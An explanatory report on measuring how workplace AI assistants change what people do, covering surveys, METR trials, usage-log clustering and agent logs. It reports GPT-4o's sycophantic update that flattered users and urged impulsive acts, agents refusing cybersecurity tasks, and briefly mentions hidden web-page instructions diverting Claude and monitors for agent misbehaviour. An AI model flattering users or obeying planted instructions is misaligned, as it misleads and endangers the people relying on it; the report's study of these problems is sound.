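OpenAI also counted messages from its business customers. Among workers outside engineering, IT and research, messages about coding grew by an average of 36% in six months. This is better evidence that these workers moved into programming if it refers to messages per person rather than total messages. Customers' messages of all kinds grew about eightfold in a year, so if the 36% refers to total messages, coding may have become a smaller part of what these workers did with ChatGPT.

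OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, surveyed workers at companies that had adopted AI. They said ChatGPT saved them 40 to 60 minutes per day of use, or roughly three to five hours in a five-day week. By contrast, Platformer describes a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers in which two-thirds of rank-and-file staff said AI saved them two hours a week or less. Section, the AI consultancy behind that survey, may gain from the impression that companies need help.

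### AI use that employers don't know about

An employer can't expect frank answers from staff about AI tools it doesn't know they use. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study in which only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to a language model, while employees at over 90% regularly used personal accounts for work. The 90% figure counts companies, so one employee with a personal account could be enough to include a firm. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders, who are not the people most likely to know about employees' personal accounts.

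University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked the employees themselves. The study covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Among its findings about people who use AI at work:

- 70% used free public tools, and 42% used tools their employer provided;
- 57% had hidden their use in some way, for instance by presenting AI output as their own;
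- 56% had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to;
- 48% had put company information into a public tool.

The last three figures include people who had done so only rarely. KPMG advises companies on AI and so has an interest in the subject, but *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) states that the university team led the design, data collection and analysis. A survey by the computer maker Lenovo gives a lower figure for a related question. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that up to a third of the 6,000 employees surveyed, all at large organisations, used AI without the IT department's oversight.

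Banning AI tools does not seem to stop unapproved use. In the Melbourne survey, 67% of employees whose organisation had banned generative AI reported breaking its rules or uploading sensitive material, compared with 33% where there was no policy. Part of that gap arises because one question asked about breaking AI policies, which employees without a policy could not do.

Workers can hide their AI use without adding tasks. A clerk, for example, may secretly use a tool to draft the same letters as always. But an unapproved tool is a natural place to try a task outside the job, because the office's log doesn't cover it.

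Even an anonymous survey probably misses some AI use. *Underreporting of AI use* describes a survey of 338 university students who answered the same questions about themselves and about their peers. About 60% admitted to using AI, but the figure was almost 90% when they described other students, one of the researchers told Chicago Booth Review. Some students may have overestimated how much others use it, and office workers have different reasons to keep quiet about their own use. An evaluator can still ask clerks what their colleagues use AI for, though the answers are more useful for finding uses than for counting them.

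### METR's trials of software developers

The simplest way to measure how a tool affects someone's work is to pick some tasks and time them with and without it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed it had made them faster.

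METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) explained in February why it no longer trusted the results. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others declined to take part, partly because they would have to do half their work without AI and partly, METR thinks, because it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

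The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures are probably underestimates because the missing tasks are the ones that AI would have shortened most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) filled in deliberately high values for the missing tasks and programmers, which raised the overall speed-up from 6% to 20%.

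The trial had a second problem that better recruitment would not have solved. Some programmers told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI agents. Comparing the same task with and without AI does not show whether someone would have chosen to do that task if they had no AI.

METR announced that it was changing the design and listed six lines of research:

1. shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay;
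2. data from programmers' ordinary work;
3. questionnaires, together with studies of how people spend their time;
4. experiments in which everybody does the same fixed tasks;
5. tests of what AI agents can do alone;
6. experiments that randomly give AI to some programmers for all their work and to others for none.

Fixing the tasks would stop participants from holding back awkward ones, but it would also prevent them from adding new ones. The last design, in which half the participants give up AI entirely, is the most useful for finding extra tasks because both groups still choose their own work and an evaluator can compare their choices. METR expects that asking people to give up AI would make recruitment even harder, and that this design would need more participants to detect the same effect.

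### A week in which every task is faster

Suppose another clerk in the housing office gets the assistant and starts using it for several jobs. The figures are invented, and the times include checking.

| Task | Time by hand | Time with assistant | Number a week before | Number a week now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a letter | 10 min | 6 min | 180 | 240 |
| Summarise a case | 30 min | 15 min | 14 | 24 |
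| Rank a day's repair requests | 3 hours | 30 min | 0 | 5 |
| Chart late rent in one district | 6 hours | 1.5 hours | 0 | 5 |
| Total hours | | | 37 | 40 |

The clerk does every task faster but works three hours longer a week. An evaluator who timed only the old tasks would find that they now take 21.5 hours a week instead of 37 and report a saving of 15.5 hours. The clerk spends those 15.5 hours and three more on new work, which therefore takes up 119% of the time saved, even more than the law of stretched systems predicts.

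Asking the clerk how long this week's work would have taken by hand overstates the time the assistant saves. The answer is 97 hours, which suggests a saving of 57 hours a week, but nobody in the office has ever worked a 97-hour week, and the clerk would have skipped the charts without the assistant.

In a note on this problem, METR (2026) calls the two measures uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. If *t*₀ is the time a task takes by hand, *t*₁ the time with AI, and *x*₀ and *x*₁ the number done before and after, they are

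old tasks: Σ*t*₀*x*₀ / Σ*t*₁*x*₀ = 37 / 21.5 = 1.72

new tasks: Σ*t*₀*x*₁ / Σ*t*₁*x*₁ = 97 / 40 = 2.43.

METR argues that the increase in the value of the work lies between these two figures. The first is too low because it ignores the benefit of moving time to tasks that AI has made faster. The second is too high because it values those tasks by the time they would have taken by hand, which nobody was willing to spend. Since this clerk's week is longer than before, the two figures are limits on the increase in value per hour of work.

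The argument assumes that people divide their time to get the most value from it, that they know how much time AI saves on each task, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. METR's own first trial casts doubt on the second assumption. If the clerk wrongly believes that the charts are quick and useful, the value of an hour's work could rise by less than even the lower figure.

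The gap between the measures grows with the speed-up. In one of METR's examples, AI makes one of two tasks five times as fast, and the gain is 67% measured on the old tasks, 124% measured by value and 200% measured on the new tasks. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that the gap has no upper limit for "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI made them quick. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would once have taken months of work, but he had built almost none before, and they take this as evidence that the apps weren't worth much to him.

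The clerk never made a rent chart by hand, probably because a chart was worth less than six hours of work, but possibly because nobody had thought of making one. The first chart would be worth far more than six hours of work if it showed that half the late rent came from one building with a broken payment system.

A later survey gave some support to the idea that a gain in speed need not bring an equal gain in value. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected a gap because it thought people were moving to less valuable tasks that AI had made easier. Its example was an interactive data dashboard, which Anthropic's staff had also listed among their new work. Only about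 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and programmers in its first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. The gap between the two answers is more believable than either answer alone, since the same people gave both.

### Later studies and studies that found no change

Several surveys from autumn 2026 fit the Berkeley pattern. In October, Hubstaff, which sells software for tracking employees' time, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 26% of those who used AI put the time they saved into additional tasks, while 46% said they were expected to handle more. Managers' demands may therefore matter more than they seemed to in the Berkeley company, where people often volunteered. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study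 finds* (Tilo, 2026) and *The real prize isn’t just doing more work; it’s redesigning work* (Hale, 2026) cover two other reports of growing workloads.

*Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an analysis in which heavy AI users worked up to 90 minutes more a day. The long days may have come before the heavy AI use, because people with too much to do have the most reason to use AI heavily.

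In the Melbourne survey, by contrast, 40% of employees in organisations that use AI said it had reduced their workload, and 26% said it had increased it. Those who reported a reduction may still have taken on extra tasks, because someone who saves two hours and adds one hour of new work has a lighter workload overall.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from studies with a comparison group. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Henseke compared people in similar occupations in countries where AI had spread to different degrees, to avoid attributing to AI changes that would have happened anyway. AI had no detectable effect on whether workers reported gaining or losing tasks. Henseke also cites an experiment in which access to Microsoft's Copilot reduced the time people spent on email but did not change the number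 or mix of their tasks.

Those results may reflect the early stage of adoption more than AI in general. Most of Henseke's interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when 12% of the workers used generative AI in their jobs. He cites a Danish study in which about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks because of AI, rising to 17% where employers encouraged its use. If the 8% held across Europe, only about 1% of all workers (0.12 × 0.08) would have gained a task. A survey that also picks up every other reason jobs change could easily miss them.

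Workers may also have saved too little time to take on extra tasks. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that AI reduced the time spent on 140 of 156 work tasks, but the average reduction across all of them was 1.9%, or about 45 minutes in a 40-hour week.

Even a fairly simple tool can change the mix of someone's work over a longer period. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a two-year study of code-completion software in which programmers shifted from managing projects towards coding. An evaluator who listed only new tasks would have missed this, because coding was already part of their job. The change shows up in the hours they spent on each task and in the project management they stopped doing.

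A council with several housing offices could test for both kinds of change by drawing lots to decide which offices get the assistant first and which get it six months later. Clerks in every office would record their tasks and hours for one week a month, starting before any office gets the assistant. Few clerks would refuse to take part, since nobody has to give up a tool they already rely on. But some clerks in the later offices would probably use a chatbot on their phones while they waited.

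## How can usage logs reveal uses that nobody listed?

Once every housing office has the assistant, the council's usage log covers every clerk and every season, so it can contain uses that a test of 20 clerks missed. But the log may grow by 20,000 requests a month, which is too many for an evaluator to read, and the evaluator has to find these uses without knowing beforehand what they are.

A classifier is a program that puts each request into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "draft a letter" or "summarise a case". It can count how often clerks do each, but only for uses that somebody has already named. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), a classifier trained on one app's categories scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on a second app, because it could not produce a label it had never learned.

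Clustering can reveal unlisted uses because a program groups similar requests first, and a person or a model names the groups afterwards. If clerks have started using the system to rank repair requests, those conversations may form their own group, and an analyst who reads its name will discover the use.

Anthropic tried both approaches on the same set of Claude conversations for *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025). It sorted individual conversations into a standard list of occupational tasks, then repeated the analysis by sorting whole clusters. The two analyses gave similar answers to broad questions, such as which occupations use AI most. This agreement is reassuring about large categories, but less so about unplanned uses, which usually start small.

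### Requests that fit no category

Out-of-scope detection gives a classifier one more possible answer, "none of these". Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a test of it from 23,700 short requests to a digital assistant. Of these, 22,500 matched one of 150 purposes, such as transferring money, and 1,200 matched none, such as "how are my sports teams doing". They compared three methods:

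- train the classifier on examples of out-of-scope requests, as a 151st category;
- reject a request if the classifier's confidence in its best guess is below a threshold;
- have one classifier decide whether the request is in scope, and another choose the purpose.

The best classifier chose the right purpose for about 96% of in-scope requests, but no method caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones. Newer models do better. On the same benchmark, *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* found that Claude caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests, while RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, caught 58.1%.

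Claude also raised more false alarms than RoBERTa. The published F1 score is 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*), where *r* is the share of out-of-scope requests caught and *p* is the share of flags that are correct. Claude's F1 score of 85.0% implies that about 84% of its flags were correct, compared with about 98% for RoBERTa, which had an F1 score of 73.0%.

Even expecting 84% of flags to be correct would be optimistic for a real log. If the test used the benchmark's standard 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests, Claude wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the in-scope ones. Suppose only 2% of the housing assistant's requests are out of scope. At the same error rates, 10,000 requests would produce 171 correct flags and about 344 false ones, so only a third of the flags would be correct.

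Results from a working system are also lower. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, used 6,492 real requests to a commercial system. A small classifier predicts each request's purpose, and a score measures how unlike the training examples the request is. If the score exceeds a threshold, a language model either picks one of the three most likely purposes or rejects them all. A lower threshold sends more requests to the language model, which costs more. When every request went to the language model, it caught 40% of out-of-scope requests, and 70% after extra training on the system's own categories. In both cases, about half the requests it flagged were in scope.

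The choice of model and the wording of the prompt can matter even more. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) gave four language models documents that belonged to none of 16 categories. The models rejected between 3.1% and 64.2% of these documents, depending on the model and the prompt. Two of the models put most of the documents into one of the 16 categories regardless of the prompt.

A flag shows only that a request fits no category, so someone still has to work out what the clerk was doing. Researchers who study clustering sometimes discard these requests, and *Agentic Clustering* (2026) mentions two earlier studies that dropped the benchmark's out-of-scope requests before grouping the rest. An evaluator looking for unplanned uses should instead set aside the requests that match a known use and cluster the others.

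### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a clustering tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user is asking for overall. The answer is at most two sentences long and leaves out names and other identifying details.
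2. A second model turns each answer into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A method called k-means groups nearby vectors. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the process until the groups settle.
4. A model reads 50 answers from each group and 50 similar answers from outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence summary. The outside answers help it identify what is distinctive about the group.
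5. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then removes any group whose summary contains private information.
6. A model arranges the remaining groups into broader ones, and analysts browse them as a tree or a map. They can colour the map by features such as language or growth.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so cost alone need not stop a council from doing a similar analysis.

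The question in the first step largely determines what analysts can find. If the question is about the topic, the tool may label both a letter about a broken boiler and a ranking of forty repair requests "home repairs" and group them together. If it is about the task, the tool will probably group the letter with other letters and the ranking with other rankings. An evaluator can run the tool once with each question.

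Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote their own questions and each received results from about 250,000 conversations. The groups could not read the conversations, so they first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. An evaluator with access to the log can avoid this problem by reading a few dozen conversations from each category.

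### How accurate are the groups?

Anthropic's staff compared 200 of Clio's descriptions with the original conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. They also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 groups and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there.

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a similar test with 18 harmful or unethical subjects, it placed 84% correctly. The researchers attribute part of that drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

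The 94% figure is weak evidence that Clio can find unlisted uses. Clio formed the small groups by itself, but the researchers gave it the 20 subjects and had it assign each group to the best match. The result shows that similar conversations mostly stay together, but not whether an analyst would notice a twenty-first subject. When Clio also created the broad groups, the researchers judged the results by eye and found them mostly sensible, but Clio had put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where an analyst interested in politics would have little reason to look.

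Most of the errors in the descriptions occurred when the model left out some of the requests in long conversations with several topics. Such omissions could easily hide new uses. A clerk who has just drafted three letters may paste in the repair requests without starting a new conversation, and the description may mention only the letters. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, and the tool puts each conversation in only one group. An evaluator could reduce these omissions by splitting conversations into separate requests first.

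### Rare uses and minimum group sizes

Suppose a use occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations. A random sample of a million conversations will contain about 10 examples. If the tool hides groups with fewer than 25 conversations (a threshold invented for this example), analysts will almost certainly miss the use, because the chance that the sample contains 25 or more examples is about one in 20,000. The sample would need about 3.4 million conversations to have a 95% chance of reaching 25. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, also an invented figure, the hidden use would occur in about 1,000 conversations each week.

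Removing the threshold might not reveal the use, because k-means puts every conversation into some group. Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per group. If the ten repair rankings were grouped with 90 conversations about sorting customer complaints, the naming model's 50 examples would include about five of the rankings, and the model would probably name the group after the complaints. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to release, so a published group can combine unrelated activities.

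The minimum number of accounts hides other uses. If a clerk ranked repairs in 40 conversations, that use would pass a threshold of 25 conversations but would still count as one account.

Stronger privacy protection tends to hide more uses. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that its layers of protection can fail. Anthropic plans to raise Clio's minimum number of users substantially after a separate audit. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar tool with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one conversation can affect the results. Under that guarantee, a use that appears in only a handful of conversations cannot stand out clearly.

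Anthropic's safety staff, unlike its researchers, run the tool without minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised people have this access. The council could also analyse its own log without a minimum. But a group of three conversations might identify a clerk, so the clerks' managers should not do the analysis.

Another way to find rare uses is to narrow the sample before clustering. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model check whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, then clustered only the conversations it flagged. Suppose 10 million conversations include 100 examples of a rare use, and an evaluator screens them for anything about housing and keeps 50,000. If all 100 examples are among those kept, the rare use makes up one in 500 conversations instead of one in 100,000, and is much more likely to form its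 own group. The evaluator still has to guess that housing is a good place to look.

### Comparing two periods

A use too rare to detect in March may be common enough to detect by June. If it doubles every month, 10 examples in a million become 40 in two months, which would probably pass a threshold of 25. Analysts therefore need to repeat the analysis and look for new or growing groups. For instance, eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that educational tasks rose from about 9% of Claude's use at the start of 2025 to more than 12% by August.

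Such comparisons work only if the categories stay the same. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different groups, so an evaluator who clusters March and June separately may mistake a change in the groups for a change in behaviour. It is safer to cluster both months together and count each group's conversations by month. Once a group looks interesting, the evaluator can define it and have a classifier count the conversations that fit the definition in both periods. Anthropic likewise recommends classifiers for measuring how common something is, and open-ended groups for learning what each category contains.

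Suppose a group has 30 conversations in a March sample of a million and 60 in a June sample of the same size. If nothing had changed and the conversations were independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of about √(30 + 60) = 9.5. An increase of 30 is 3.2 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 1,300 comparisons. But among 5,000 groups, about four would show an increase this large by chance. The evaluator should check the fastest-growing groups on a fresh sample before reporting a trend.

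A real increase may come from new users rather than a change in anyone's habits. If 50 more housing offices sign up in May and their clerks rank repairs from the first day, that use will grow even if every existing clerk works as before. A council can check this in its own log by comparing the same clerks in both months.

### Records of agents' actions

An AI agent working by itself may search files, run programs and send messages, so one request can produce hundreds of log entries. Analysts have begun to apply similar methods to these logs. Anthropic, for example, studied about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people.

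*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that breaks an agent's record into single actions. It summarises each action, leaving out task details, then turns the summaries into vectors and plots them on a map. It compares sets of records and highlights actions that are much more common in one set than in the others. A human reviewer decides whether any of these actions are a problem, so nobody has to list possible problems in advance.

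The tool is meant to find misbehaviour by agents, but an evaluator could also use it to compare the log from free play with the log from daily work. Actions that appear only in the daily work log would be worth checking for uses that the test missed.

An agent can take an unusual action to fulfil an ordinary request. For example, a clerk may ask only for a letter, and the agent may open the repairs database to write it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that some behaviour is abnormal only in relation to the intent of the task, so a monitor needs to know the intent as well as the action. The evaluator should read the request alongside the action before concluding that the operator has found a new use.

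### Seven steps for analysing a log

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a general procedure. The contributors come from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and several other organisations. Most of their examples involve evaluations of AI agents, but the steps also suit the housing office:

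1. **Define the purpose.** The evaluator wants to know whether clerks use the assistant for anything outside the list of tested uses.
2. **Prepare the database.** The evaluator removes tenants' personal details and incomplete records, and adds each clerk's team.
3. **Explore the logs.** The evaluator reads a sample that includes very long and very short conversations, searches for words such as "rank" and "translate", and takes notes.
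4. **Refine the question.** "Are there unplanned uses?" becomes something detectable, such as "Does the clerk ask the assistant to put cases in order?"
5. **Develop a scanner.** This is an automated check, often a language model with written definitions and examples. It should quote the passage that supports each answer.
6. **Validate the scanner.** People label a sample themselves, and the evaluator compares their labels with the scanner's.
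7. **Use the results.** The evaluator compares teams or months, or passes urgent cases to someone who can act on them.

The reading in the third step can reveal behavior that nobody thought to search for. In Dubois and colleagues' example, AI agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The researchers read some of the logs and found that the agents were refusing to do parts of the work. They then searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but missed some refusals that the agents had phrased differently. A language-model scanner with four categories later matched the human labels on 99% of 400 samples.

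A scanner for unplanned uses is unlikely to do as well, because unplanned uses are much harder to define than refusals. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category and asking the scanner to explain each case it puts there, which can reveal patterns that nobody noticed while exploring. They also recommend checking a sample of the cases the scanner did not flag.

Suppose the scanner puts 400 of the month's 20,000 requests under "other", and a reviewer confirms that 300 of these are unlisted uses. The reviewer also reads 200 of the remaining 19,600 requests and finds two more unlisted uses. This suggests that the scanner missed about 196 (1% of 19,600) and caught about 60% of the unlisted uses (300 of 496). Because the estimate of the number missed is based on only two cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 24 to 700. Reading a few hundred more requests would narrow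 it considerably, though Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size for this kind of check as an open question.

### What a log leaves out

Usage logs often don't show the purpose of a request. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot determine what a user intends or what happens after the conversation. So the log may not show why a clerk wanted the repair requests ranked.

Asking a model to guess the purpose can introduce more errors. Anthropic warns that when a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even without evidence. In its invented example, Claude has to state each user's attitude to running and decides that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running. The evaluator should allow the answer "unclear", then ask the clerks about the requests marked that way.

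The published Clio results and the 2026 pilot also leave out Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who reaches Claude through its programming interface. Organisations would normally give their staff an assistant in one of these ways. A council that relied on Anthropic's published figures would therefore learn only about people using personal accounts, some of them at work. To learn about its own clerks, it would need to keep and study its own log.

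A use that involves several products may not show up in any one log. A clerk could have the council's AI assistant summarise forty repair requests, paste the summaries into a spreadsheet and have the spreadsheet's AI rank them. The assistant's log would contain forty ordinary summaries, and the spreadsheet company's log would contain a request to sort forty rows. An evaluator could recognise the use only by combining the two logs or watching the clerk work.

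The model that labels the conversations can also make a use seem worse than it is. Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to point out problems anyway, so it may label a group of conversations about ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". The 3% error rate comes from groups based on topics, and Anthropic cautions against applying it to judgements about behaviour or emotions. If the model names a group of the clerks' conversations "make unauthorised housing decisions", the evaluator should read some of them before anyone questions the clerks.

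## Which unplanned uses have AI companies found, and which did their tests miss?

A council searching its own log can compare the uses it finds with a list of those it tested. Companies that make general chatbots have no such short list, and some uses were already very common before a company changed its product or tests to account for them. Most of the operators in these cases were members of the public, though some were at work.

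### Personal advice from ChatGPT

Many people ask ChatGPT for advice about their relationships, feelings and private decisions. After a faulty update in April 2025, OpenAI realized how much this use mattered.

The update made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday. By Sunday, staff had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

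Before the release, OpenAI had run four kinds of check:

- automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality;
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked with the model;
- safety tests, mostly of direct harm by malicious users, but also of answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health;
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company looked at their ratings and behaviour.

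The model generally did well in the automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the checks specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of the expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable, and the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model rewarded for winning approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not its advice is good.

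The tests missed a fault in the model, its excessive praise, and the way people used the model made that fault more dangerous. Overpraising a poem is mostly harmless, but praising a plan to stop taking medicine could kill someone. OpenAI acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Some staff knew about the use, since OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance. But that work was not yet part of the pre-release checks, so the people who approved the update had no test for it.

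Asking for such advice was a permitted use that the tests barely covered. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described its goal as helping users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities", and a decision about a marriage fits that description.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if users' ratings were good. In October 2025 it added two subjects to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). One was emotional reliance, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships or obligations. The other was mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania.

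The new tests gave poor marks to a model that was already in use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model, using the share of answers that did not break the company's policy:

| | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the August model would have failed much less often in ordinary use. The company also wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers and used them both to train the model and to test it, so the model may have improved more on the test than elsewhere. Clinicians found that the October model gave 42% fewer undesired answers about emotional reliance than GPT-4o, which is older than the model in the table. The clinicians agreed with one another about 71% to 77% of the time.

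Long conversations were another weak point, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists them among the situations in which its safeguards needed strengthening. Single-question tests cannot show how a model responds to someone who has been confiding in it for weeks. In 2026 OpenAI tested how its model handled risks across several conversations.

### Health questions

In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that over 5% of ChatGPT messages were about healthcare. A quarter of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, and over 40 million people did each day. By July, more than 300 million people a week were asking health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

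No sudden failure drew attention to this use, but OpenAI's work with doctors is an early sign that the company had noticed it. That work had been going on for two years when *Introducing ChatGPT Health* came out in January 2026. More than 260 doctors helped the company work out what makes an answer helpful or harmful.

The result was HealthBench, which OpenAI contrasts with exam-style questions and generic accuracy checks. An exam question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, but a worried person may leave out the most important symptom, and a good answer then begins by asking about it. HealthBench uses realistic conversations, and doctors write the marking criteria for each one. The criteria include whether the answer is clear, takes account of the person's circumstances and tells them to seek care when they should.

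OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another comparison, in which doctors wrote answers to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other doctors compared these with answers from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, they rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, then available to free users, above those written by doctors. This is good evidence about the quality of written answers, but it doesn't show what people do after reading them, and a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient.

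OpenAI also monitors health answers in live use. The share with at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but the company did not report the starting share. The share could have fallen from about 7% to 2% or from about 0.7% to 0.2%, and with billions of messages a week, that difference would mean many wrong answers.

OpenAI also changed the product. In January, it introduced ChatGPT Health to a small group as a separate space where people could connect their medical records. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) observed that the new features formalised what many people were already doing, such as uploading test results and asking about symptoms. OpenAI stated that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". However, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* described a woman in San Francisco who entered her mother's symptoms and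 received a warning of a possible stroke. The EU AI Act treats promotional statements as evidence of a system's intended purpose, so under a similar rule the story would count against the disclaimer.

Users then didn't follow the new plan either. People with access to the health space had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. For example, someone looking for a recipe might mention a food allergy without thinking of this as a health question. An evaluator who studied only the health space would have missed most of these conversations. In July OpenAI changed the design so that, with permission, ChatGPT can draw on a person's health records in any conversation.

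### Claude Code and Cowork

Anthropic built Claude Code for programmers, who give it a goal and let it read files, write code and run commands. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) says developers used it for coding "and then quickly began using it for almost everything else".

Some of the first signs of unplanned use came from Anthropic's own staff. *Claude Cowork*, an Anthropic product page, describes how marketing and data staff began to bypass the chat interface and use Claude Code to build tools and mine data. Anthropic saw the same pattern outside the company. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had for some time been calling Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, because a tool that can run commands can do almost any task on a computer. An evaluator could have used the same reasoning to predict these uses without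 usage logs.

Anthropic described no tests of Claude Code on office work when it announced Cowork. It did warn of risks that the two products share: Claude may delete files if it misunderstands an instruction, and attackers can hide instructions in web pages to divert it. Programmers usually keep old versions of their files and can undo a bad change, but a Cowork user with a folder of scanned receipts may have no other copy. A test with programmers could therefore have underestimated the harm from a deleted file.

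Cowork, released on 12 January 2026, offers much the same abilities in a form for people who don't program. Users choose which folders Claude can see, and Claude asks before taking any significant action. At first Cowork was available only on plans costing $100 or $200 a month, but within two weeks Anthropic had extended it to cheaper plans and business customers.

Anthropic released Cowork early to learn what people would use it for, and encouraged them to try things they didn't expect to work. This resembles free play with a very large number of operators, except that these users were working on their own files and nobody else checked the results before they used them.

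Later data suggest that people supervise the same task differently in the two kinds of product. Anthropic (2026) found in June that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Some of those prompts may have been long and careful, but an evaluator who had tested blog writing only in the chat product would have greatly overestimated how much Claude Code users checked the output.

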